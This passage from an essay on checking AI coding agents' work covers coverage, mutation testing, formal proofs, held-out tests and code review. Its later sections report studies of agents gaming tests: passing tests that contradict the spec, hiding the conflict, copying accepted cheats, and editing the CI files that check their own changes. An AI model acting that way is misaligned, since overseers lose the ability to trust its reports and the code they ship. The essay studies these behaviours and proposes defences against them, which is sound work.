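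When the models wrote tests from buggy code, coverage was only weakly related to bug detection in every comparison. In one example, a function should treat two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters, but the buggy version returns "not equal" when Java stores them as different types. Given this code, the model wrote a test that requires "not equal". The test runs the faulty line and so adds to coverage, but it passes with the bug present and would fail if somebody fixed it.

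A coverage report is most useful as a list of code that no test runs. Not every line on the list is worth testing, and Google has developed a version of the report, called Productive Coverage, that does not treat them all as equally important. A coverage target such as 90% is riskier when an agent writes the tests, because the agent can reach the target with tests that check nothing useful.

### Planting faults on purpose

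Mutation testing measures fault detection directly. It starts from a suite that passes. A tool makes a copy of the code with one small fault in it, called a mutant. It might replace `>=` with `>`, swap "and" for "or", or delete a statement. The tool then runs the tests on the mutant. If any test fails, the tests have killed the mutant, and if they all pass, it has survived. After repeating this for many mutants, the tool can calculate a score:

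mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (mutants generated − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original on every possible input, so no test can kill it. If the shop sells only in whole dollars, changing `total >= 100` to `total > 99` makes no difference. If it also charges cents, the two versions treat an order of $99.50 differently. No program can identify every equivalent mutant, so in practice people or heuristics sort out the survivors. The mutation score leaves out equivalent mutants, so if the tests kill 40 of 50 mutants and 5 of the survivors are equivalent, the score is 40/45, or 89%. A team that overlooks the equivalent ones will report 80%.

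The shop's two discount tests, at $50 and $150, have full line and branch coverage. Now the tool plants a fault that starts the discount just above $100:

| Order | Correct code charges | Mutant charges | Does a test of this order kill the mutant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | $50 | No |
| $150 | $135 | $135 | No |
| $100 | $90 | $100 | Yes |

Only a test at exactly $100 detects the fault. Customers place such orders because a discount on orders of $100 or more encourages them to fill their baskets to that amount. The team can see from the surviving mutant which test is missing, and the new test stays in the suite.

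With 10,000 mutants and a test suite that takes five minutes, naive mutation testing needs about 35 days of machine time. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) explains how Google made it practical. Its tool mutates only lines that a proposed change touches and that tests already run, with one mutant per line. It shows the author and reviewers at most seven surviving mutants per file, and it skips code such as logging statements, where a test would be pointless. This filtering took work to develop. Google's developers at first called 85% of the reported mutants unproductive, according to *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021).

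Petrović and colleagues analyzed almost 15 million mutants from six years of mutation testing. Developers who kept seeing mutants in a file wrote more tests for it over time, and those tests killed a growing share of later mutants. Developers who saw only coverage results showed no such trend. Projects chose whether to join, so more motivated teams signing up may explain part of the difference.

The study also tested whether planted faults resemble real ones. It examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google had fixed, all in code that the existing tests ran, and generated mutants for the affected lines. For 1,043 of the bugs (70%), the tests that existed before the fix missed at least one mutant that a test added with the fix caught. A developer who had seen that mutant and written a test for it might well have found the bug, though the study can't show how many developers would have written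 one.

The other 30% of bugs show what mutation testing misses. The researchers examined 50 of them, and for 23 they knew of no kind of mutation that would have helped. Some of these were in the configuration and others in the specification. If the shop's managers wanted the discount to start at $80 and the programmer understood $100, the tests may kill every mutant, but the discount will still be wrong.

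### Language models that plant faults and write the tests

Ordinary mutation tools apply fixed rules, so they plant arithmetic errors more readily than privacy violations. Meta's ACH system uses a language model to plant faults of a chosen kind. Engineers describe a concern in plain words and supply an example of a past fault, and the model creates a mutant by planting a similar fault in another part of the code. If no existing test detects the fault, ACH uses separate prompts to have the model judge whether the mutant is equivalent to the original and then write a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

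In late 2024, Foster and colleagues applied ACH to 10,795 classes (units of code) from seven of Meta's platforms. It produced 9,095 mutants that the existing tests didn't catch, classified 4,660 of them as real faults, and wrote 571 tests. Of these, 277 added no line coverage, so a team that accepted only tests that raise line coverage would have rejected almost half. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed and judged 36% relevant to privacy. The system used Llama 3.1 70B, which is now very old.

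*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) repeatedly feeds surviving mutants back to the model and reports mutation scores of about 89% on two sets of small programming exercises. A firm could have an agent do the same with its own code, but it should be careful about setting the score as a target. Zhao and colleagues found that mutation scores, much like coverage, help to compare models, but within one model's output they correlate only weakly with the detection of real bugs. Some tests that kill mutants merely check details of how the code currently works, so they fail whenever somebody rewrites it harmlessly. Google's system shows developers the surviving mutants and lets them decide what to do about them, without calculating a score.

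Meta has since tried writing tests for a single change and then discarding them. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a risky change, infers what it is meant to do and lists the ways it could go wrong. The system plants each of those faults in the old code, writes tests that detect them, and then runs the tests on the new code. A test that passes on the original code and fails on the new code may have caught a bug. However, the failure proves only that behavior has changed, which may have been intended.

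Most candidates were false alarms. Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the researchers asked 41 engineers whether a change in behavior was intended. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. Dismissing a false alarm took an engineer only a few minutes, so finding each serious bug took little staff time. The computing demands were greater, and Meta ran the system overnight and only on high-risk changes. Meta also used language models and fixed rules to screen out false alarms, which cut the human review load by about 70%.

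### Checking against rules and references

Each test so far compares one input with one expected answer. Property-based testing replaces the expected answer with a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool tries hundreds or thousands of random inputs to find one that breaks the rule. For the shop, a rule might be that splitting an order into more parcels never changes the shipping charge. Testing this rule would have exposed the original shipping bug even if nobody had thought to test with two mugs.

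The main difficulty is finding rules that are both true and useful. "Adding an item never makes an order cheaper" is false, because a $99 order costs $99 and a $100 order costs $90 after the discount. "No order costs more than the sum of its prices plus shipping" is true, but it doesn't catch the faulty discount, which also satisfies it. Random inputs also usually miss narrow boundaries. If the tool draws totals evenly between $0 and $1,000, to the cent, 1,000 draws have about a 1% chance of including exactly $100, so the team still needs its boundary test.

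A reference implementation, meaning another program that already gives the right answers, removes the need to write rules or expected results. When the shop rewrites its checkout, it can run 100,000 past orders through the old and new versions and compare the totals. If the past orders are representative and independent, this comparison has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing a fault that affects one order in 10,000. Fifty tests drawn at random from the same orders would miss it 99.5% of the time.

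Video games provide an extreme case. By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games from the finished programs, a job that used to take volunteer teams years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that this work suits agents because a program can check the result against the original. In the strictest form, called matching decompilation, the rebuilt code must compile to exactly the same bytes as the original. A version that behaves differently can't pass this check, so an agent can make any number of attempts without producing a false pass. With an ordinary test suite, as the 1,000 tasks showed, every retry lets more wrong changes through.

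Rebuilt code that matches the original perfectly can still be hard to read, and it reproduces the original's bugs. Most business changes are meant to alter behavior, so the old version can serve as a reference only for the behavior that should stay the same. After the shipping fix, for example, orders sent in one parcel should cost what they did before, and an engineer needs to examine only the differences among the other orders. For this comparison, the shop has to keep the old version running, stop both versions from charging real cards, and filter out harmless differences such as timestamps.

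### Held-out scenarios and flaky tests

Held-out tests are tests that the agent can't see or edit while it writes the change. An acceptance scenario from customer service, such as the two-parcel order, works well as one. Jarmak reports that in 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks, one model submitted work in all of its runs, but an external check accepted only 44% of it. Held-out tests mainly require time from people who understand the requirement. These people also have to replace scenarios occasionally, because an agent that receives detailed failure messages gradually learns what the hidden tests contain.

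All these methods rely on a test giving the same result each time it runs on the same code. A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails, often because it depends on timing, the network or the order in which tests run. If each of 4,000 tests fails at random once in 10,000 runs, a third of all CI runs will fail even if the code is correct. Teams usually respond by rerunning failed tests, but this also hides real faults. A timing fault that makes a test fail 80% of the time will still pass about half the time if CI allows three tries. An agent may also respond to a random failure by changing correct code.

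A team can control flakiness by running each new test many times on unchanged code and rejecting it if the results differ. ACH, for instance, proposes only tests that pass consistently. When an old test becomes flaky, the team can remove it from the required checks and give someone a deadline to fix it. Until then, the behavior it tests is unprotected, so the list of behaviors should show the gap. CI should also record reruns, so that a reviewer can tell a first-try pass from a pass on the third try.

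Sometimes the tests don't run at all. *Silent Success* describes nine cases in which people drew a stronger conclusion than their evidence allowed, including a release gate that passed on checks it had never run. In seven of the nine, a single query, command or comparison would have revealed the problem. A team can apply a similar check to a test suite by comparing the number of tests that ran with the number that should have, and blocking the merge if they differ.

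### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A machine-checked proof covers every input in its scope. An engineer or an AI system states in a formal language what the program must do, for example that every total of $100 or more gets a 10% discount, and then writes a proof that the program does this. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step. If the proof covers the discount function, nobody needs to think of testing $100.

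Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs suits language models because it doesn't matter if they write nonsense. The checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. As with matching decompilation, retries don't make the check less reliable. The obstacle used to be the labor required, since verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem showed how far the cost of formal verification had fallen. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, or feeding it many unusual inputs to try to make it crash. Anthropic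 and Theorem turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements. Proving these statements covers every input up to a size limit, not just those a fuzz test tries.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that programs built from 239 fuzz tests exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. The proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, and to a mathematical model of that processor and of Linux. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), adds that during this work Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

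For a library that reads files from strangers, this is a much stronger guarantee than a passing test run. But most of these proofs don't show that the libraries give correct answers. A discount function that never gave anyone a discount would satisfy a no-crash proof. The proofs also don't cover other ways of calling the library or versions compiled for other processors. Work has already begun to address some of these limits. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows its published specification, which is a claim about correct output. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents an end-to-end proof for a program on x86, the far more common processor family.

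Faults can also lie outside what the proof describes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib exposed a memory fault in the runtime of Lean, the system used to verify it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes a similar point about a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 translated Anthropic's own agent software into a formal language, which led to 16 pull requests with bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider the bugs real and the method excellent for finding them, but say it doesn't establish whether the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification. They argue that the difficult work is now deciding what to prove, since AI does much of the proving.

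An acceptance process should therefore record the statement that was proved, with its limits, and have someone who knows the requirement read it. If the statement wrongly applies the discount above $100, the checker will still accept a valid proof of it. The shop would probably benefit more from proving that its image uploader can't corrupt memory than from proving its shipping rules, which change every few months.

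### Whether agents' changes arrive with tests

These methods need tests to work on, and many agent changes add none. Dautovi and Wu compared 1,454 agent-written pull requests with human-written ones from the same repositories, matched as closely as possible by date and size. Using their tool, VeeReview, they found that agents changed code without matching test evidence less often than people did, the opposite of what they expected. This held for all four kinds of test, although the difference for integration tests wasn't statistically significant. For unit tests, they found no matching evidence in 42.3% of the relevant agent changes and 48.4% of the human ones.

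VeeReview's verdicts are too unreliable to support the conclusion that agents test more carefully. The tool uses a language model to judge three of the four kinds of test. Dautovi and Wu had decided in advance that it needed to agree with human labels at least 80% of the time, but it agreed between 4% and 60% of the time. The two human raters also barely agreed with each other, so their labels can't be used to measure the tool's accuracy. When the researchers reran it on identical pull requests, about a quarter of its verdicts on individual kinds of test changed.

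The unit-test verdict is more repeatable because a fixed rule decides it from the files. But the rule accepts an existing test file with a similar name, whether or not its tests run the changed code. The difference between agents and people on this measure disappeared after adjusting for size, linked issues and whether the change included tests.

The share of pull requests that included tests is simpler to count and easier to trust. It was 32.5% for agents and 23.7% for humans. The rate depends heavily on which changes are in the sample. Among the agent pull requests for which the researchers found no human match, 45.8% included tests. These percentages don't measure how good the tests were.

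A firm can check this for its own bug fixes by running each new test on the unfixed code, as FrontierCode does, to confirm that the test fails. It can then add a few deliberate bugs to the lines the agent changed and see whether any test fails. Both checks take machine time rather than a reviewer's time, and they work the same way whether a person or an agent wrote the change.

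## Keeping the check independent of the agent being checked

A coding agent can't influence the answer that a held-out test expects. But it can read and edit most tests in a repository, and add its own. A passing run can then lose its value as evidence if the agent builds the same misunderstanding into both the code and its tests, satisfies the tests without doing the task, or changes the tests or the CI configuration used to check its work.

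### One misreading in both the code and the test

Suppose the online shop's policy reads "Customers may return an item within 30 days", and everyone in customer service knows that the days count from delivery. An agent that adds online returns counts them from the order date instead:

```
def can_return(order, today):
    return (today - order.ordered_on).days <= 30
```

The agent then writes a test for an order that a customer placed on March 1 and received on March 8:

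```
assert can_return(order, date(2026, 3, 31))
assert not can_return(order, date(2026, 4, 1))
```

Both lines pass. Under the real policy the customer has until April 7, so the shop will refuse a week of valid returns. The test also makes the mistake harder to correct. If a colleague fixes the function, the second line fails, and an agent asked to repair the failing run may put the mistake back.

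This test does well on the usual measures, coverage and mutation testing, because it runs every line and fails when a mutation changes `<=` to `<` or 30 to 31. But neither measure can expose the mistake, because the test oracle (whatever determines whether an output is correct) came from the same misreading as the code.

People also make this mistake when they test their own work. The risk is greatest when no existing test runs the new code, which is common. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) examined 4,882 agent pull requests from the AIDev dataset. Existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java projects and 27.0% in Python projects. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, existing tests ran none of the changed lines, so any tests the agent added were the only ones that could detect a fault there.

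Mocks can also carry a misreading into a test. A mock is a stand-in that returns a fixed answer in place of a real component, such as the delivery company's tracking service. If the agent misreads this service as reporting dates in the shop's time zone, its mock will report them that way too, and the test will pass. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of agents' commits to tests add mocks, against 26% of other commits. Mocks also keep tests fast and stop them from charging real cards, so the higher share isn't a fault in itself.

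### How often agents satisfy the tests without doing the task

An agent can also understand the requirement but pass the tests without meeting it, by exploiting how the work is graded. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is hard to measure in ordinary work because a shortcut can look like an honest mistake.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and to stop and report any flawed tests, so every pass meant an agent had broken its instructions. On realistic tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9% of the time.

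A year later, Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, used the same approach with newer models. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. Each model made 120 attempts:

| Model | Attempts in which it cheated | Of these, reports that clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
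| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 (69%) | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 (100%) | 0 |

These figures don't show how often agents cheat at work, because no agent could pass these tests honestly. The instructions were also somewhat unclear, because they told the agent to follow the specification but also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added guidance that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is an acceptable outcome, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. However, they hadn't planned this comparison in advance. Wording also had less effect on the harder tasks in the earlier study, where stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

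The lack of disclosure is harder to excuse, because the models usually recognized the conflict. DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-5.6 Sol recognized it in their reasoning in 95% of the attempts in which they cheated, but clearly explained it in only 27%. A reviewer who read only "all tests pass" would have had no reason to look further. Asking a model about its behavior in advance doesn't help much either. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, yet it was one of the models that cheated.

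AI developers publish similar measurements in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. On Anthropic's impossible coding problems, Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time by default and 20.0% when told not to, according to *Section 4a*, a digest of the model's April 2026 system card. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. AllThings.How reports that Opus 4.7 also cheated 45% of the time by default, but only 12.5% when told not to. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every leading model it tested, including those from other developers, exploited its specifications. Grok 4 did so the most and the Claude models the least.

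Agents also cheat on tasks that they could finish honestly. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used AI judges to examine 3,810 passing runs for evidence that the agent had deliberately earned credit by improper means. On SWE-Bench Pro, they confirmed such violations on 24% of the tasks passed by Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5, 11% for Claude Fable 5.1, 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

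Many of these violations involved finding the reference solution, which doesn't exist for most of a firm's new work. Luo and colleagues report rates of about 1% to 13% for several of these models on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1. The models also ran under different settings, so comparisons between them are rough. Still, the recent drop matches other evidence. OpenAI used a different measure, how often a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible, and reports a fall from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

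Test exploitation is probably far less common in everyday use than in tests designed to elicit it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that attempts to get around safety or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses inside the company. That figure doesn't measure test exploitation, though, and a long task can involve many responses.

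The rates depend heavily on the model, the task and the instructions, so a firm should measure its own. It can take twenty finished tasks, put one wrong expected value in each task's tests, and count how often the agent reports the conflict. It should repeat this whenever it changes models, because successive releases can differ as much as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 did.

### What agents learn from accepted work

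Most of these measurements involve one agent working alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that could see each other's work, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each programming problem had one faulty test that an agent could pass only by breaking a rule in its instructions. In the main experiments, which used the model gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

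The label affected how often agents cheated, but rejecting cheats didn't stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw the cheats, nearly all of which were marked as rejected, cheated too. Cheating also spread without any labels. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

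Other results are more encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every problem had a faulty test, though faulty tests are presumably rarer in real projects. The study therefore shows how cheating can spread once it has begun but doesn't measure how often it begins.

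Agents read a firm's merged code as a record of accepted work before they write more, so wrongly accepted code may do harm beyond its own defects. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an audit note reversed the acceptance of a cheat, so removing the bad code seems safer than leaving it in place with a comment. Starting each task in a new session may also help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

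Warnings helped most before anyone had accepted the cheat. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 did after two. In a separate experiment, 82% still cheated after a warning when the record already showed the cheat as accepted. A person who finds a faulty test should therefore fix it, or at least mark it as faulty, before assigning more agents to that part of the code.

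### Changes that alter their own checks

Tests and the instructions that tell CI which tests to run are usually both files in the repository, so an agent can edit them in the same pull request as its code. It might drop a slow group of tests from the CI run, for a good reason or a bad one, and CI would still show a green check if the remaining tests passed. Unless CI takes its instructions from somewhere the pull request can't edit, the agent can influence how its own code is checked.

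Editing existing tests is often legitimate, because an intentional change in behavior requires updating the tests for the old behavior. Agents don't seem to edit existing tests more than people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of 6,582 pull requests with signs of agent use and 3,122 without, which found that agents more often added tests, while people more often modified and deleted existing ones. These counts don't show whether the deletions were justified.

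*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on changes to CI. It draws on 26,999 merged pull requests from open-source projects with more than 100 stars. Of these, 21,855 came from a newer version of AIDev, which covers only agents. The other 5,144 came from MOSAIC-3M, a dataset split almost evenly between agents and people. All the pull requests were opened in June or July 2025 and merged by the end of August.

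About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both application code and infrastructure, which includes CI instructions and the files that define how software is packaged and deployed. More than 70% of these mixed changes touched CI or deployment pipelines. The researchers paired each mixed change with a change by the same agent to application code but not infrastructure. Both changes in a pair also had to be in the same kind of project area and the same programming language, touch a similar number of application files, and either both include tests or both lack them. This produced 687 pairs from AIDev and 80 from MOSAIC-3M, along with 79 pairs of human changes for comparison.

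| Matched changes | Mixed changes merged without recorded review | Application-only changes merged without recorded review |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | 43.1% | 47.2% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 56.2% | 42.5% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M | 19.0% | 21.5% |

"Without recorded review" means that nobody except the author left a comment or a review. These merges were fast, with a median time of about half an hour. About half of agents' mixed changes merged with no sign that a second person had looked at them, a much higher rate than for people's mixed changes. Agents' changes that included infrastructure got slightly more scrutiny than their other changes in AIDev and less in MOSAIC-3M, although the second difference narrowly missed statistical significance. So the study doesn't establish that maintainers are less careful with infrastructure than with an agent's other work.

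This may be partly because project insiders use agents to speed up their own work and merge it themselves. Soualhi and Suleiman therefore ran a separate analysis of 2,232 pull requests of all kinds from outside contributors, who can't merge their own changes. Maintainers reviewed 82.7% of the human contributions and 63.6% of the agent contributions. After adjustment for size, tests and the project's popularity, the odds of review were 63.7% lower for agent contributions. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this figure sounds larger than the 19-percentage-point difference in review rates.

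The pull requests are from June to August 2025, and both agents and review habits have changed since. Public records can also miss review that happened elsewhere, such as in a private chat or on a call, and, like the earlier AIDev figures, they don't show whether the person who ran the agent read its work. Somebody with permission had to merge each outside contribution and may have read it first. Private firms may have stricter rules. A firm can query its own records to find how many merged changes edited CI files and who other than the author approved them.

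### Making the check independent, and what it costs

The most direct remedy for a shared misreading is to have someone else write a few tests from the requirement, without looking at the agent's code. For the returns policy, a customer service employee could specify that an item ordered on March 1, delivered on March 8 and returned on April 3 should be accepted. As with held-out scenarios, the main drawback is the staff time required, and some requests will take longer because writing the cases exposes a disagreement about the rule. Asking a second agent takes less staff time, but it may misread the same ambiguous sentence in the same way, just as several AI reviewers may miss the same fault.

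Held-out tests make it much harder for an agent to fit its code to the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for each feature, and held back tests that combined those features, such as a database query that joins, groups and filters at once. Nearly all agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but Claude Code scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The gaps tended to be wider on larger programs. The researchers call this gap reward hacking, although an agent that honestly fails to make the features work together would produce the same result. The distinction matters little when deciding whether to accept code, because the visible tests overstated its quality either way.

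Zhong and colleagues found that hiding all the tests cut cheating to nearly zero but also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and prevented agents from editing them, but agents could still fit their code to the tests they saw. A reasonable compromise is to show the agent the tests for individual features and hide the tests that combine features. The firm then has to store the hidden tests where the agent can't access them and make sure they check only what the requirement states.

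Under separate ownership, named people must approve changes to certain files. This prevents unnoticed edits to the tests, but in Ozer and Nti's main study only 27 of the 264 cheating attempts involved editing the test file. In the rest, the agent rewrote its solution to pass the bad test. Ownership also creates a lot of review work if it covers every test file, because 42.9% of the agent-supported pull requests in the comparison cited by *Testing with Coding Agents* included tests. A firm can reduce this work by letting agents add new test files without approval and requiring an owner's approval only when they change or remove existing tests.

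For CI files, Soualhi and Suleiman recommend named owners, no automatic merging, and approval from at least one person other than the author. In their data, 9% to 10% of agents' pull requests touched infrastructure of any kind, so a rule limited to CI files would affect fewer. The main drawback is delay. Mixed changes that somebody reviewed took a median of 15.6 hours to merge in one dataset and 49.8 in the other, though this may be because difficult changes were more likely to get a review. The rule also works only if agents cannot change the branch protection settings that enforce it.

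Reporting deleted or skipped tests takes less work. CI can count the tests that ran, compare their names with those on the main branch, and show the reviewer any that are missing. This doesn't catch a test that still runs but now expects a different answer, so CI should also run the old tests against the new code. These checks take extra machine time and produce false alarms when somebody renames a test or changes behavior on purpose, but the author can explain those changes in the pull request.

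Agents also need an acceptable way to stop when a task is flawed. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the attempt and flag the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, with a relatively small loss of performance on solvable tasks. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Someone has to answer the flags, or engineers will be tempted to tell the agent to get the tests passing.

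## Keeping human review effective as the number of changes grows

A human reviewer can catch a mistake that the code and its tests share, such as counting a 30-day returns period from the wrong date, but only if they give the change enough time and attention. A recorded approval doesn't show that they did, so an organization needs other ways to check whether its reviewers still read what they approve.

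### Finding out whether anyone reviews

Public records show people reviewing only a small share of agents' changes. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, 2026) examined the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev's curated subset. They found that 61.4% had no recorded review and another 22.7% had reviews only from AI. People visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

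It would be easy to conclude that maintainers neglect agents' work in particular. The researchers checked this in the repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people:

| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests (9,616) | People's pull requests (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI reviewers | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

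In this part of the curated subset, agents' changes were slightly more likely to be reviewed than people's changes (71.1% against 65.5%). People took part in reviewing both about equally often (30.1% and 30.8%), but they were much less likely to be the only reviewers of an agent's change. In the rest of the subset, about 74% of agents' changes had no recorded review. So a project's habits seem to matter more than whether an agent wrote the change, although the comparison doesn't adjust for the size or complexity of the changes.

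People who take part in a review don't always judge the code. In the shared repositories, about 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% of their comments on people's changes. Duma and colleagues count nearly all other comments as human review, including "LGTM" ("looks good to me") and "thanks", but they count silent approvals as no review.

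A firm can learn more from its own records, because it can find out which employee ran each agent. For every change merged last quarter, it can check whether a different person approved it and whether that person commented. The firm should also count the changes that were merged despite failing a required check, since platforms usually let administrators override these checks. These records don't show whether the reviewer understood the change. To find out, a manager could pick ten approved changes a month and ask each reviewer, a day after the approval, what the change did and what might have gone wrong.

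The rejection rate is an unreliable measure of how carefully people review changes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a manual analysis of rejected agent pull requests, which found that most were rejected because reviewers abandoned them, they were duplicates, or the build or tests failed. In another study it cites, most rejected pull requests had no comments on specific lines. The rate may therefore rise because reviewers are busier or because two agents fixed the same bug, and it may fall because people are approving changes without reviewing them.

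A better sign of careful reading may be a comment that names an existing function, file or other item outside the change. Farrag found such references in 6.5% of 92,042 comments on specific lines of agents' changes, though the true share is probably higher because the method misses many of them. In one case, an agent had documented a way to run evaluations, and the reviewer pointed out something nobody could learn by skimming the diff: users more often call a different function, defined in a file the agent hadn't touched.

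### Whether reviewers get used to approving

Reviewers may also become less careful as they see more of an agent's work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews made over about seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in AIDev. They divided the reviews into ten groups by how much experience the reviewer had with agents' changes at the time. For waiting time, they instead compared each person's earlier and later reviews.

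| Measure | Least experience | Most experience |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours (earlier reviews) | 13.5 hours (later reviews) |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, line comments fell by 22%, and the wait grew about 3.5 times. The 14.5 points may overstate how much individual reviewers changed. If the heaviest reviewers wrote most of the reviews in the most experienced group, part of the gap reflects differences between them and other reviewers. Comparing each person's earlier and later reviews gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% didn't change.

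The reviewers may have been right to approve more changes, since agents improved during 2025. Yu and colleagues tested several alternatives to habituation as an explanation. Their tests narrow the possibilities but don't establish which explanation is correct.

Between January and June, approval of people's changes fell from 37.8% to 29.1%, while in the same repositories approval of agents' changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, so reviewers didn't become more lenient in general. The changes didn't get smaller either, so reviewers weren't approving more just because they had less to read. But better agents would also produce this pattern. A single improved product is unlikely to explain the rise, because among people who reviewed several agents, approval of Copilot, Codex and Devin rose by similar amounts (9 to 10 points). However, all three were updated that year, so they may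 have improved together.

The researchers also fitted a separate model for each reviewer and found that approval rose with the number of reviews that person had done, with little trend by calendar date. This is some evidence that reviewers were not simply responding to better agents. However, experience and calendar date are hard to separate because a person's experience can only grow as time passes.

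Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56), which Yu and colleagues consider the strongest sign of habituation. I would expect some of that correlation even without habituation, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to write.

The study did not measure the quality of the agents' code, and it acknowledges that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved. The longer wait doesn't show that reviewers read more carefully, because it includes the time a change spent in the queue.

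When an AI agent improves, reviewers can have good reason to trust it more, but if they also check its changes less carefully, more faults can get through. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those, so 2 get through. If the agent improves until only 4 in 100 are wrong, but reviewers catch just 30% of those, 2.8 get through. To know whether this is happening, a firm has to measure what share of faults its reviewers catch.

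### What experiments show about automation and attention

Researchers who study automation have long worried about complacency, in which people check a system less closely because it is usually right. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* applies the related idea of automation bias to code review. Automation bias makes people more likely to accept a system's wrong recommendations and to miss problems it failed to flag. Language models make review harder because their code tends to look plausible even when it is faulty.

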